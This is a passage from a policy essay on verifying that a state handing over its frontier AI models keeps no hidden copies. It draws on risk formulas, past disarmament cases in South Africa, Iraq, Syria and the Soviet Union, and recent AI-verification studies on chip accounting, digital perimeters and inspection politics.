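People who hold the strict and the risk-tolerant positions could use these formulas and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a strict receiver has a prior suspicion of 20 per cent, thinks a retained copy would lead to disaster nine times in ten, and expects the transfer to reduce the danger by only 1 percentage point, because states that keep their own models might deter each other. It should tolerate a residual risk of 1.1 per cent, which requires a detection probability of about 96 per cent. The table shows what happens if a more tolerant adviser persuades the receiver to change its inputs.

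| Change to the strict receiver's inputs | Highest tolerable risk | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 96% |
| Prior suspicion is 5%, not 20% | 1.1% | 79% |
| A retained copy leads to disaster 10% of the time, not 90% | 10% | 56% |
| The transfer reduces the danger by 10 points, not 1 | 11% | 50% |
| All three changes | 100% | no inspection needed |

Together, the adviser's three changes lower the required detection probability from 96 per cent to zero, with no improvement in the inspectors' instruments. The receiver should then accept the transfer even if it knew that the holder had cheated. Few people would go that far, but the table shows that little of the disagreement is about inspection.

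The two sides also tend to disagree about whether *q* can change. Someone who is risk-tolerant might argue that a holder will probably not cheat if it faces a good chance of being caught and a heavy punishment, so the prior suspicion should be low and a modest search is enough. The strict reply is that the holder expects to gain so much that it will still be tempted, however well inspectors search. They may also disagree about *c*, the chance that the copy is somewhere inspectors know to look. If a strict receiver thinks *c* is 40 per cent and needs a detection probability of 96 per cent, it will refuse the transfer however many inspectors the holder admits, unless it can find informants or other evidence that does not depend on a list of places.

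A receiver that cannot raise *d* can still lower *k* by staying ahead of the holder's models, though this reduces *B* if the transfer was meant to stop development. It can also lower *q* by choosing a holder with more open institutions, or by keeping the holder's incentive to cheat small.

### When the loss has no limit

Some people think the loss from a hidden model has no limit, because a government that used it to seize permanent control, or lost control of it, could permanently end humanity's prospects. If *L* is infinite, the highest tolerable risk, *B*/(*k* × *L*), is zero for any finite *B*. A receiver that was not already certain of the holder's honesty would then need a detection probability of 100 per cent. No inspection can provide that, so it would have to refuse every transfer.

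But the same argument would also make it accept every transfer. If the race between states has any chance of ending in an unlimited loss, refusing the transfer has an infinite expected loss too. The formula then cannot rank the two choices, even if one is a thousand times more likely to lead to disaster.

The receiver can still compare the probabilities. If it thinks the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the transfer has a 4 per cent chance, including the risk from a hidden model, it should prefer the transfer however bad the catastrophe is. This works only if the two catastrophes are equally bad. If the race might lead to human extinction and a hidden model to a lasting dictatorship, the receiver has to decide how much worse one is than the other. If it thinks the dictatorship would be half as bad, it can count each percentage point of that risk as half a point.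 Others might reasonably choose a very different ratio, and inspections could not show which was right.

The comparison also becomes unreliable when the probabilities are very small. To distinguish a 0.1 per cent risk from a 0.2 per cent risk, a receiver would need far better evidence about the holder, the model and the race than anyone has. For AI, even whether a risk is 2 or 20 per cent is mostly a matter of opinion.

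Deterrence also fails if the holder's leaders believe that a hidden model would give them everything they want. The required detection probability, *G*/(*G* + *C*), is then so close to 1 that no realistic search or punishment would deter them. A receiver that suspects they believe this would have to assume that they will keep a copy if they can, and consider whether the transfer is still worth accepting.

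## What past disarmament cases show about things kept back

No state has handed over its frontier AI, but governments have given up weapons, or promised to, and outsiders have had to judge whether they kept any. South Africa, Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union are useful cases because outsiders eventually learned a good deal about what each had done. South Africa invited inspectors in, Iraq had to accept them after losing a war, Syria accepted them to avoid air strikes, and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that provided for no inspectors.

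### South Africa: bombs that were already gone

South Africa completed its first nuclear device in 1979 and had six by November 1989, when its government decided to stop. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the president ordered engineers in February 1990 to dismantle all six and an unfinished seventh. They melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991. Ten days later, an agreement took effect that opened all of South Africa's nuclear material to IAEA inspectors, who arrived after the bombs had been dismantled.

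In October of that year, South Africa declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It did not have to say what the uranium had been for, but outside observers guessed correctly, as Robert Kelley recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). Kelley, an American weapons engineer, took part in the nuclear inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

The IAEA's first assessment, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), "found no evidence" that the declared lists of facilities and material were incomplete. The agency's team had visited every place it asked to see, including Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where it found no evidence of nuclear testing. This was accurate, because South Africa had never exploded a device there, but in the 1970s it had dug two shafts at the site for a nuclear test. The agency also had no information suggesting undeclared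 facilities, although the factory that had made five of the six bombs stood about 15 kilometres from the main nuclear site. The factory no longer held any nuclear material, so South Africa arguably had no duty to list it.

In March 1993, six months after that verdict, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. On 17 March he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before his speech.

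The inspectors could no longer count the bombs, so they tried to work out how much bomb material South Africa could have made. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. An enrichment plant divides it into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. The uranium-235 in the two streams should add up to the amount that went in, so a shortfall might mean a hidden stock.

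In 1992 the plant's uranium figures did not add up. Its managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but kept looser track of the depleted uranium, because it was worth little. In a hypothetical plant, 100 tonnes of natural uranium would contain about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If 110 kilograms left in the enriched product, the depleted stream should hold the other 600. A 5 per cent error in measuring that stream would be 30 kilograms, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

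The team went back four times, read many thousands of operating records, and compared the numbers on surviving bomb parts with the workshop's logbooks. By September 1993, the discrepancy at the plant that had made the bomb uranium had shrunk enough for the IAEA to call it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was right. The team was lucky to have the records, because agreements of this kind require states to keep them for only five years, and many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

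The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. No contradicting evidence has emerged since. That absence is stronger evidence than it would be in most countries, because the party that won power in 1994 had little reason to protect the secrets of the government that built the bombs.

### Iraq: weapons found, then weapons imagined

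In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time and question anyone. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA had been inspecting before the war. Within weeks, Kelley writes, the inspectors found secret facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material.

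That September, the inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn and seized reports describing the bomb programme. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. By the end of 1992 the inspectors had destroyed most of the nuclear facilities and dealt with the highly enriched uranium. More came out in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the military head of the former weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the obstruction and handed over a large batch of documents it had been withholding. It did not admit until that year that it had made biological weapons.

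The inspectors also made mistakes. They feared that their mission might end early, so they destroyed centrifuge parts and whole buildings before anyone had examined them thoroughly. When they later asked about these things, Iraq often replied that the inspectors should know what they had destroyed. They also accused Iraq of activities that had never happened, because samples had been contaminated at the IAEA. Because of rumours, a dam engineer went to a construction site near Mosul, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a hidden reactor. Neither search found anything.

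Inspections in Iraq stopped in 1998, the year of American air strikes, and did not resume until late 2002. By then the United States had linked Iraq to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and accused it of restarting its nuclear programme. Kelley says that much of what governments told the inspectors in 2002 rested on suspicions about ten years old, which the inspectors had settled long before. Ifft cites Curveball, an informant who made false claims about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. He also recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and the inspectors had unlimited access.

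In early 2003, nuclear inspectors searched the files of Iraqi trading companies and found no sign of a renewed nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that March and found no such programme either. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

Saddam Hussein encouraged the suspicion that Iraq still had banned weapons. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had worried about letting Iran see how weak Iraq was. A holder that has given up its AI models might also want to leave its rivals in doubt, for the same reason.

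Even in Iraq, the inspectors did not find everything. In 2014, some kilograms of uranium compounds, far too little for a weapon, turned up in Mosul. The IAEA had apparently not known about them when it cleared Iraq two years earlier.

### Syria: a declaration nobody could confirm

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Under Russian and American pressure, and to avert air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to join the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, oversaw their removal in 2014. All the declared chemicals have since been destroyed, and inspectors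 have confirmed that the 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed too.

The OPCW never confirmed that Syria had declared all of its chemical weapons. Its monthly report of 24 May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, counts 26 issues that the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014. Seven had been resolved, and the other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

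Meanwhile, Syria went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In April, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. In July 2020, the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had. Syria did not, and in 2021 it lost its voting rights, an unprecedented step, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

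Inspectors got proof that Syria had kept back chemical weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites, arranged interviews with former weapons experts and handed over boxes of documents. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites Syria had never listed. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, wrote that the inspectors had long suspected fraud but could not prove it (*How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*). He says the inspectors found more than 70 munitions, along with ingredients for sarin.

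In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to its declaration, and the OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July. In August, inspectors watched 42 aerial bombs being destroyed, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. In early November, they identified equipment that had probably been involved in making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

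The OPCW suspects more than 100 locations besides the 26 that Syria declared, and by May it had visited just over 20. Some evidence has already been lost. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo to the inspectors, but they then disappeared. Israel also bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Syria's envoy to the OPCW does not believe that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

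### The Soviet Union: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and possession of germ weapons but set up no system for checking compliance. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials claimed to be complying while the country expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was hidden in institutes presented as civilian medical research.

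In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ifft credits this leak with exposing the illegal production. It did raise the alarm, and the United States accused the Soviet Union the following year. But the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

The most damaging evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the organisation behind the programme's civilian front, moved to the United States in 1992. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit some sites, but the visits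 stopped within a few years, and Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to them. Outsiders still cannot say with confidence what became of all of the programme.

This history gives a receiver reason not to rely on an informant coming forward. If 20,000 people had known enough to expose the programme, and each had one chance in a thousand of telling a foreign government, about 20 would have done so. Yet the first senior defector left 14 years after the treaty took effect. Loyalty, fear and official secrecy must have made each person's chance of telling much lower.

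### Which cases would have passed the test

The table applies the American standard of the 1970s to the four cases. Its last column is a judgement made with hindsight.

| Case | What the state kept back | When outsiders had proof | Significant violations found in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, from 1991 | No weapons or bomb material, as far as anyone knows | Nothing to prove | Yes, since there were none |
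| Iraq's nuclear programme, from April 1991 | Secret plants, material and documents | From the first weeks until 1995 | Yes |
| Syria's chemical weapons, from 2013 | Bombs, rockets and ingredients for sarin | May 2026, after more than 12 years | No |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1975 | A whole weapons programme | 1989 to 1992, after 14 to 17 years | No |

Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only because Iraq had lost a war. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected three declared facilities there and missed the programme entirely. After the war, inspectors had powers that no undefeated state has accepted, and a holder of AI models would be unlikely to grant them.

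The treaty was supposed to stop Assad from gassing people, and he continued to do so. That counts against the argument that Syria complied well enough because a few dozen munitions are minor beside 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and threatened none of its neighbours. American officials might have judged a few hidden Soviet missiles by that reasoning. The inspectors raised doubts about Syria early enough, but the response failed because Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and the American missile strikes of 2017 and 2018 were isolated acts.

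Syria is nevertheless a strong case for the risk-tolerant position. Without the agreement, Assad would have had all 1,300 tonnes during a long civil war, and rebels might have captured whatever he left behind. So a disarmament agreement can fail to remove every weapon and still be better than no agreement. Supporters of a stricter standard can reply that Assad kept a small part of his arsenal, while a holder that keeps one copy of its best model keeps all of that model's abilities.

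The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to judge. The United States could have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet violation may not have changed the balance between the two countries. If it had, the United States would have learned the programme's full extent far too late. People who favour strict verification can argue that the case shows a government can sign a ban and then hide an entire industry. More risk-tolerant readers can answer that the treaty had no verification measures, so the case doesn't show how well verification works.

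### Missed weapons and false suspicions

Syria and the Soviet Union show how long a government can hide things from people who already suspect it. In both cases, as in Iraq in 1995, a breakthrough came when people with inside knowledge changed sides or lost power. Inspectors in Syria got better evidence in 18 months of cooperation than in the previous decade of questioning. A receiver in a control transfer should therefore keep inspection rights for decades, even if the first searches find nothing.

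Kelley warns that inspectors tend to lose inspection rights they do not use. The IAEA can in theory demand a special inspection of a suspicious place, but he thinks it has forfeited that right by hardly ever using it. The receiver should also spread out over time whatever it offers the holder in return. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and opened about 20 facilities to inspectors, but it quickly stopped cooperating once the United States and Britain had agreed that it had made great progress and sanctions were lifted.

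Suspicion of Iraq led to far more deaths than the undeclared weapons in Syria did. Iraq was also punished over weapons it had already given up. False accusations make honesty less attractive, as in Avenhaus's model, and a holder that saw what happened to Iraq might reasonably conclude that disarming would not protect it.

The invasion of Iraq did help persuade Libya to open up about its weapons programs, because Libya's leaders feared they would be next. But such a threat also frightens governments that have no hidden weapons, and they cannot satisfy their accusers by handing something over.

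Outsiders also struggled to tell sound accusations from poor ones. In the early 1980s, the United States was right to accuse the Soviet Union of making germ weapons at Sverdlovsk, but its unproven charge about toxin attacks in Southeast Asia gave sceptics a reason to doubt the Sverdlovsk accusation too.

How much other governments trusted a state mattered as much as the physical evidence. South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret and shredded the files, and Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991. Most governments believed South Africa, which was changing its political system and answered nearly every question. It was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection. Iraq had lied repeatedly, so its claims to have destroyed the remaining weapons carried little weight. By 2002, the American government was so suspicious that a clean search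 could hardly have reassured it, which is consistent with the residual-risk calculation.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Weapons programmes leave physical evidence that copying model weights does not, because copying uses up no raw material and produces no waste. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that entered a plant with the uranium that left it, since bomb material has to be made from existing material. In Syria, inspectors found traces of a chemical warfare agent in samples from rotting, buried barrels. In Iraq, river samples helped show that the country was not secretly making plutonium.

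The chip accounting that Harack and colleagues recommend is the closest equivalent to the uranium balance. It might reveal a model that the holder had trained and never listed, but not a second copy of a listed one, and it would have the same measurement problem as in South Africa. A holder with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year (100,000 × 8,760). If its records were uncertain by 5 per cent, about 44 million chip-hours would be in doubt, enough to run 20,000 chips for three months.

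Hiding a model also takes fewer people and places than hiding a weapons programme. The Soviet germ programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Syria's chemical weapons programme may have used more than 100 undeclared locations. One engineer could copy a model file, and one official could keep it in a safe. Defectors and documents revealed much of what was hidden in the historical cases, but a secret this small might produce neither.

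Assad's use of sarin revealed that he had kept some back, because sarin leaves residues that laboratories can match with a state's known production methods. The use of a retained AI model would be harder to trace, because another model or a person might have written the same code or plans. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the chips that run the model.

An honest holder of an AI model would also find it harder to prove that it had kept no copies. South Africa could show inspectors damaged bomb parts whose numbers matched its logbooks, but a holder that has deleted every copy of a model has nothing comparable to show. Kelley's first lesson from the nuclear cases is that nobody should destroy evidence before analysts have studied it thoroughly. For AI, this means the holder should keep its access logs and storage records, and delete its copies only while inspectors watch.

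Some holders will also keep copies by accident. A company with thousands of backup disks could find a forgotten copy of its old model years after the transfer, much as uranium turned up in Mosul. If it expected to be treated as a cheater, it would have a strong reason to say nothing. The parties could agree in advance not to penalize a holder that promptly reports a stray copy. In June 2026, Syria's new government corrected the declaration it had inherited from Assad, and it regained its rights within weeks.

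## What AI verification can show today, and who decides that it is enough

The inspectors who checked South Africa's uranium used methods that the IAEA had been improving for decades. AI inspectors would have far less to work with, because many of the tools they would need have not yet been built or tested. Four studies published between November 2024 and November 2026 give fairly hopeful assessments of how well such tools could verify what happens in large data centres, but most of that work does not help to find a stray copy of a model. Even with good tools, governments would still have to agree on how much certainty is enough.

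### What the studies consider possible

Harack and colleagues give the broadest assessment. In their Oxford report, they judge which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
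| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These ratings are judgements, and the report's summary gives no probabilities for them, but they rest on pessimistic assumptions. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones.

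The change from "no" to "yes" for data centres depends on a particular design. Suppose a company has promised not to train any model above a certain size. While its chips work, equipment on the data centre's network records a short code for each piece of data, like the digital fingerprint of a weights file. The codes reveal nothing about the data, but they would not match if the company later substituted different data. The company then sends the encrypted data to a second data centre on neutral ground, which both sides built and guard together. A computer there checks the data against the codes, runs the agreed tests and reports only whether the company kept its promise.

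Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install the network equipment in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and owners would have to replace their old ones. No known system yet achieves the full design.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of the RAND research institute and colleagues, divides verification into six "layers". Three monitor hardware, using security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so together they would cover each other's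 weaknesses.

The people-based layers could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They conclude that states "could eventually verify compliance", which is also a judgement, drawn from existing research and 18 interviews with experts. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

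In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider three tasks: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a country is testing the same model it actually uses. If countries let them in, inspectors could begin the first task immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. The second task "appears difficult". Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of feasibility and development time, and think the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research before they can be used. They are still hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

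The Safe AI Forum published the newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November. In it, Chinese and Western researchers discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the abstract, these mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. That is less specific than the other studies, but it is useful that researchers from the two leading AI powers can describe the problem in the same terms, although they were not negotiating for their governments.

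Neither the summaries of the three longer studies nor the abstract of the fourth gives a probability of finding a covert AI project. *How to Catch a GPU* comes closest, with an estimate of how much hidden computing power monitors might miss. A receiver therefore has to translate phrases like "could eventually verify" into a probability for itself, and reasonable people could read the same phrase as 80 per cent or 99 per cent. If the receiver's prior suspicion is 20 per cent, a clean search leaves a residual risk of about 5 per cent when the detection probability is 80 per cent, but only 0.25 per cent when it is 99 per cent.

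### Copies are harder than training runs

Most of this research concerns large training runs and hardware whose location inspectors know. Baker and colleagues limit their paper to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. Scher and colleagues, writing for MIRI, propose an agreement that also restricts the scale of training.

A retained model's computing use is far below that scale. Five thousand chips working for three months use about 11 million chip-hours. One copy of a trillion-weight model running day and night for a year on 16 H100 chips uses about 140,000, a little over 1 per cent of that, and a copy that nobody runs uses none.

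A receiver could misread the Oxford ratings for a similar reason. Handing frontier models to an international body looks like pooling resources, which Harack and colleagues rate as verifiable today because joint institutions usually give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the shared resources. The rating does not cover what a member still has at home. They also ask how a receiver can check that shared knowledge is authentic and complete, but a sender can share everything it knows about a model and still keep the model.

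In a footnote, they describe a closer parallel, cyberweapons. They consider robust agreements on producing these weapons infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. A frontier model is easier to control than a cyberweapon during training, which takes a large building full of chips. Once the model is trained, a state can store it just as secretly.

The most useful tool against copying is what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter, a boundary around a data centre that data cannot cross without the other side noticing. One version cuts every outside connection, another records all traffic, and a third uses two keys, one from each side, to encrypt everything that leaves. Someone who copied an encrypted weights file could not use it without both keys, so the number of copies would matter much less.

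They warn that a perimeter is imperfect and that a receiver who wants extremely high certainty should combine it with other measures. They also wrote in 2025 that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with skilled hackers. An honest holder therefore could not be sure that nobody had stolen its weights before the transfer.

A perimeter also gives no information about the time before it existed. The receiver has evidence about a model's whole history if the company trained it inside a perimeter from the first day, but if the company trained it two years earlier on ordinary servers, the receiver must rely on the company's account of those two years. States that might want a transfer later could therefore build perimeters now and use them for every new frontier model. Unrecorded copies of older models would still exist, but they would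 matter less as newer models overtook them. This approach works only if the parties start before they pause development, because a pause would leave the older copies close to the frontier.

For a copy that is already outside, the receiver has to rely on people, and studies disagree on how well that works. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and cite strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement should depend on staff alone. The two more cautious views fit a retained model better, since very few people need to know about it.

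Suppose, for illustration, that each of Baker's six layers has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret training project, and that the layers are independent. Together they would have a 98 per cent chance of exposing it. None of the three hardware layers can detect a copy on an unused drive, so only the three that rely on people remain, and their combined chance is 88 per cent. If the interviews and the whistleblower programme both depend on the same few loyal engineers, they would probably succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance to 75 per cent. The 50 per cent figure may be too high when only one or two people know the secret.

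### Three inspections or seven

Even if researchers could measure detection probabilities, governments would still have to decide which ones to accept. Daley thinks designers of AI agreements should study the 1963 test ban dispute, in which Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington demanded seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking sometimes required a visit to the site. A visit could reassure the Americans, but it also gave them an opportunity to spy. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

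Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unidentified tremors a year, and five of them were secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors chose which sites to visit at random and always recognised a test site. With three visits they would have about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and with seven about 55 per cent. If there were only one secret test, their chances would be 6 and 14 per cent.

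Better instruments could have replaced some of the visits. If seismologists had reduced the number of unidentified tremors from 50 to 20, three visits would have given a 60 per cent chance of catching one of the five tests, slightly better than seven visits gave with 50 tremors. Inspectors could also have improved their odds by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Part of the disagreement was therefore technical, and research could have narrowed it.

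It could not have settled the matter, though. Someone who thought that a few small tests would teach the Soviet Union very little, and that a 28 per cent chance of exposure was enough to deter them, could have accepted three visits. But anyone who thought a single secret test was dangerous would have rejected both offers, because 14 per cent is not much more reassuring than 6. What one undetected test was worth mattered more than the four-visit gap between the two governments' positions.

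Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how politicians used this kind of uncertainty. His example is muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but estimates of its usefulness to a cheater depended on assumptions about the rock, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed the difficulty of muffling a test and what would happen to a government that was caught. Both sides made technical arguments, but the science did not determine how much confidence either side required.

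He expects the same argument over AI. Officials would have to decide what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Some objections would expose real defects, and others would be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He thinks the advantage goes to whoever can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

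People who ask for more inspection are not necessarily trying to prevent an agreement. One way to tell is to ask critics, before the tests begin, what detection probability would satisfy them. A critic who says 95 per cent has set a standard that engineers can try to meet. One who will not name a figure is like the metaphysical school in the SALT debates, which no inspection could have satisfied. This test is rough, because an honest critic might reasonably want to know how dangerous the model is before naming a figure.

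Daley proposes testing the objections systematically. Independent teams would try to defeat the verification system under conditions the parties had agreed on beforehand, and would disclose who paid them and how uncertain their results were. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive parts and publish only the conclusions. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new engineering doubt each time an agreement came close. However, if the sides do not trust the panel, they will also dispute its conclusions.

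### How secrecy and suspicion feed each other

Gallagher's history supports the last of three warnings that Daley takes from arms control. The first comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows a state is complying can also reveal its weak points. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can check it. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and an inspector who examines one may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

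An AI data centre has features of both. It is big and uses a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed below a limit might also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

Daley's second warning is that better analysis can make inspection more threatening. A series of harmless reports on chip use might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and combining them with satellite images and job advertisements might reveal its plans. The other side can also store the data and reanalyse them years later with stronger AI, so a state that agrees to share data has to allow for what future systems might find.

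These problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents in the other country use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard, and meeting that standard takes more access, so the fear of spying grows. Daley argues that AI speeds up this cycle because it improves both monitoring and spying. As a result, better monitoring technology could make an agreement less likely.

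Daley supports this with arms control scholarship and offers no measurements, so the mechanism is plausible but not established. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample because both governments accepted it despite its intrusive inspections. When both governments want an agreement badly enough, they can accept some spying to get it.

Daley's technical answer is "filterability", designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can confirm that only the compliance result leaves the building. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe is meant to do this. Secrets are harder to protect when a machine cannot settle a question and a person has to look. Harack and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases an assessor who had seen a state's most sensitive data might have to live in isolation for years, although they think this would be unworkable in most situations. Daley considers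 it still a conjecture that any system could protect secrets this well against a hostile state.

Filterability suits a narrow claim, such as the size of one training run. The receiver in a control transfer needs to know that no copy exists anywhere, which is a much broader claim. The parties could still filter part of the check by having an agreed program search the holder's declared storage for files that match the transferred weights and report only matches. This would keep the holder's other files private and would probably catch forgotten backups. It would be much less useful if the holder had disguised a copy, and no use if the copy were in undeclared storage.

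### Whether dangerous weapons get stricter checks

If governments chose verification standards mainly by how dangerous a weapon was, a receiver of AI could expect strict verification for the most powerful models. Wan, Miars and colleagues tested this idea in *Trust but Quantify*, using 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University. They had only a two-day research event in April 2026 to do the work, but it is an unusual attempt to put numbers on the question.

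Each agreement received a score from 0 to 100 based on six things: how many verification mechanisms it has, how much access inspectors get, whether the inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, whether it provides for national technical means such as satellites, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions.

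| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Long-range nuclear forces | 58.7 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear forces | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.4 |
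| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | 13.8 |

The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but scores among the lowest. Open Skies, which limits no weapon, scores above the high-risk average because its flights give members considerable access and start automatically.

The scores depend on how much weight each of the six items gets. Wan and colleagues weighted the items unequally because they thought equal weights would overvalue some parts of a verification system. They gave a weight of 2 to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and 1.5 to automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life. Inspectors' independence and the provisions on satellites got lower weights because the team saw them as parts of the institutional framework that do not check weapons directly. Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the rankings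 change.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one treaty scores 80 for the number of its mechanisms and 20 for access, while another scores 30 and 60. With equal weights, the first treaty wins by 50 to 45. If access counts double, the second wins by 50 to 40. Wan and colleagues conclude that access and automatic inspections matter most, but they give automatic inspections less weight than the number of mechanisms.

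Some of the scores also look odd. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors and under which the Soviet Union hid an entire industry, scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers from its leading members visit any station at any time. The score measures what checks a treaty provides for, not how well they work. The INF Treaty scores high, for example, but did not help the United States learn about the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. The 14-point gap is therefore fair evidence that governments tend to check dangerous weapons more closely, but a difference of a few points between two treaties means very little.

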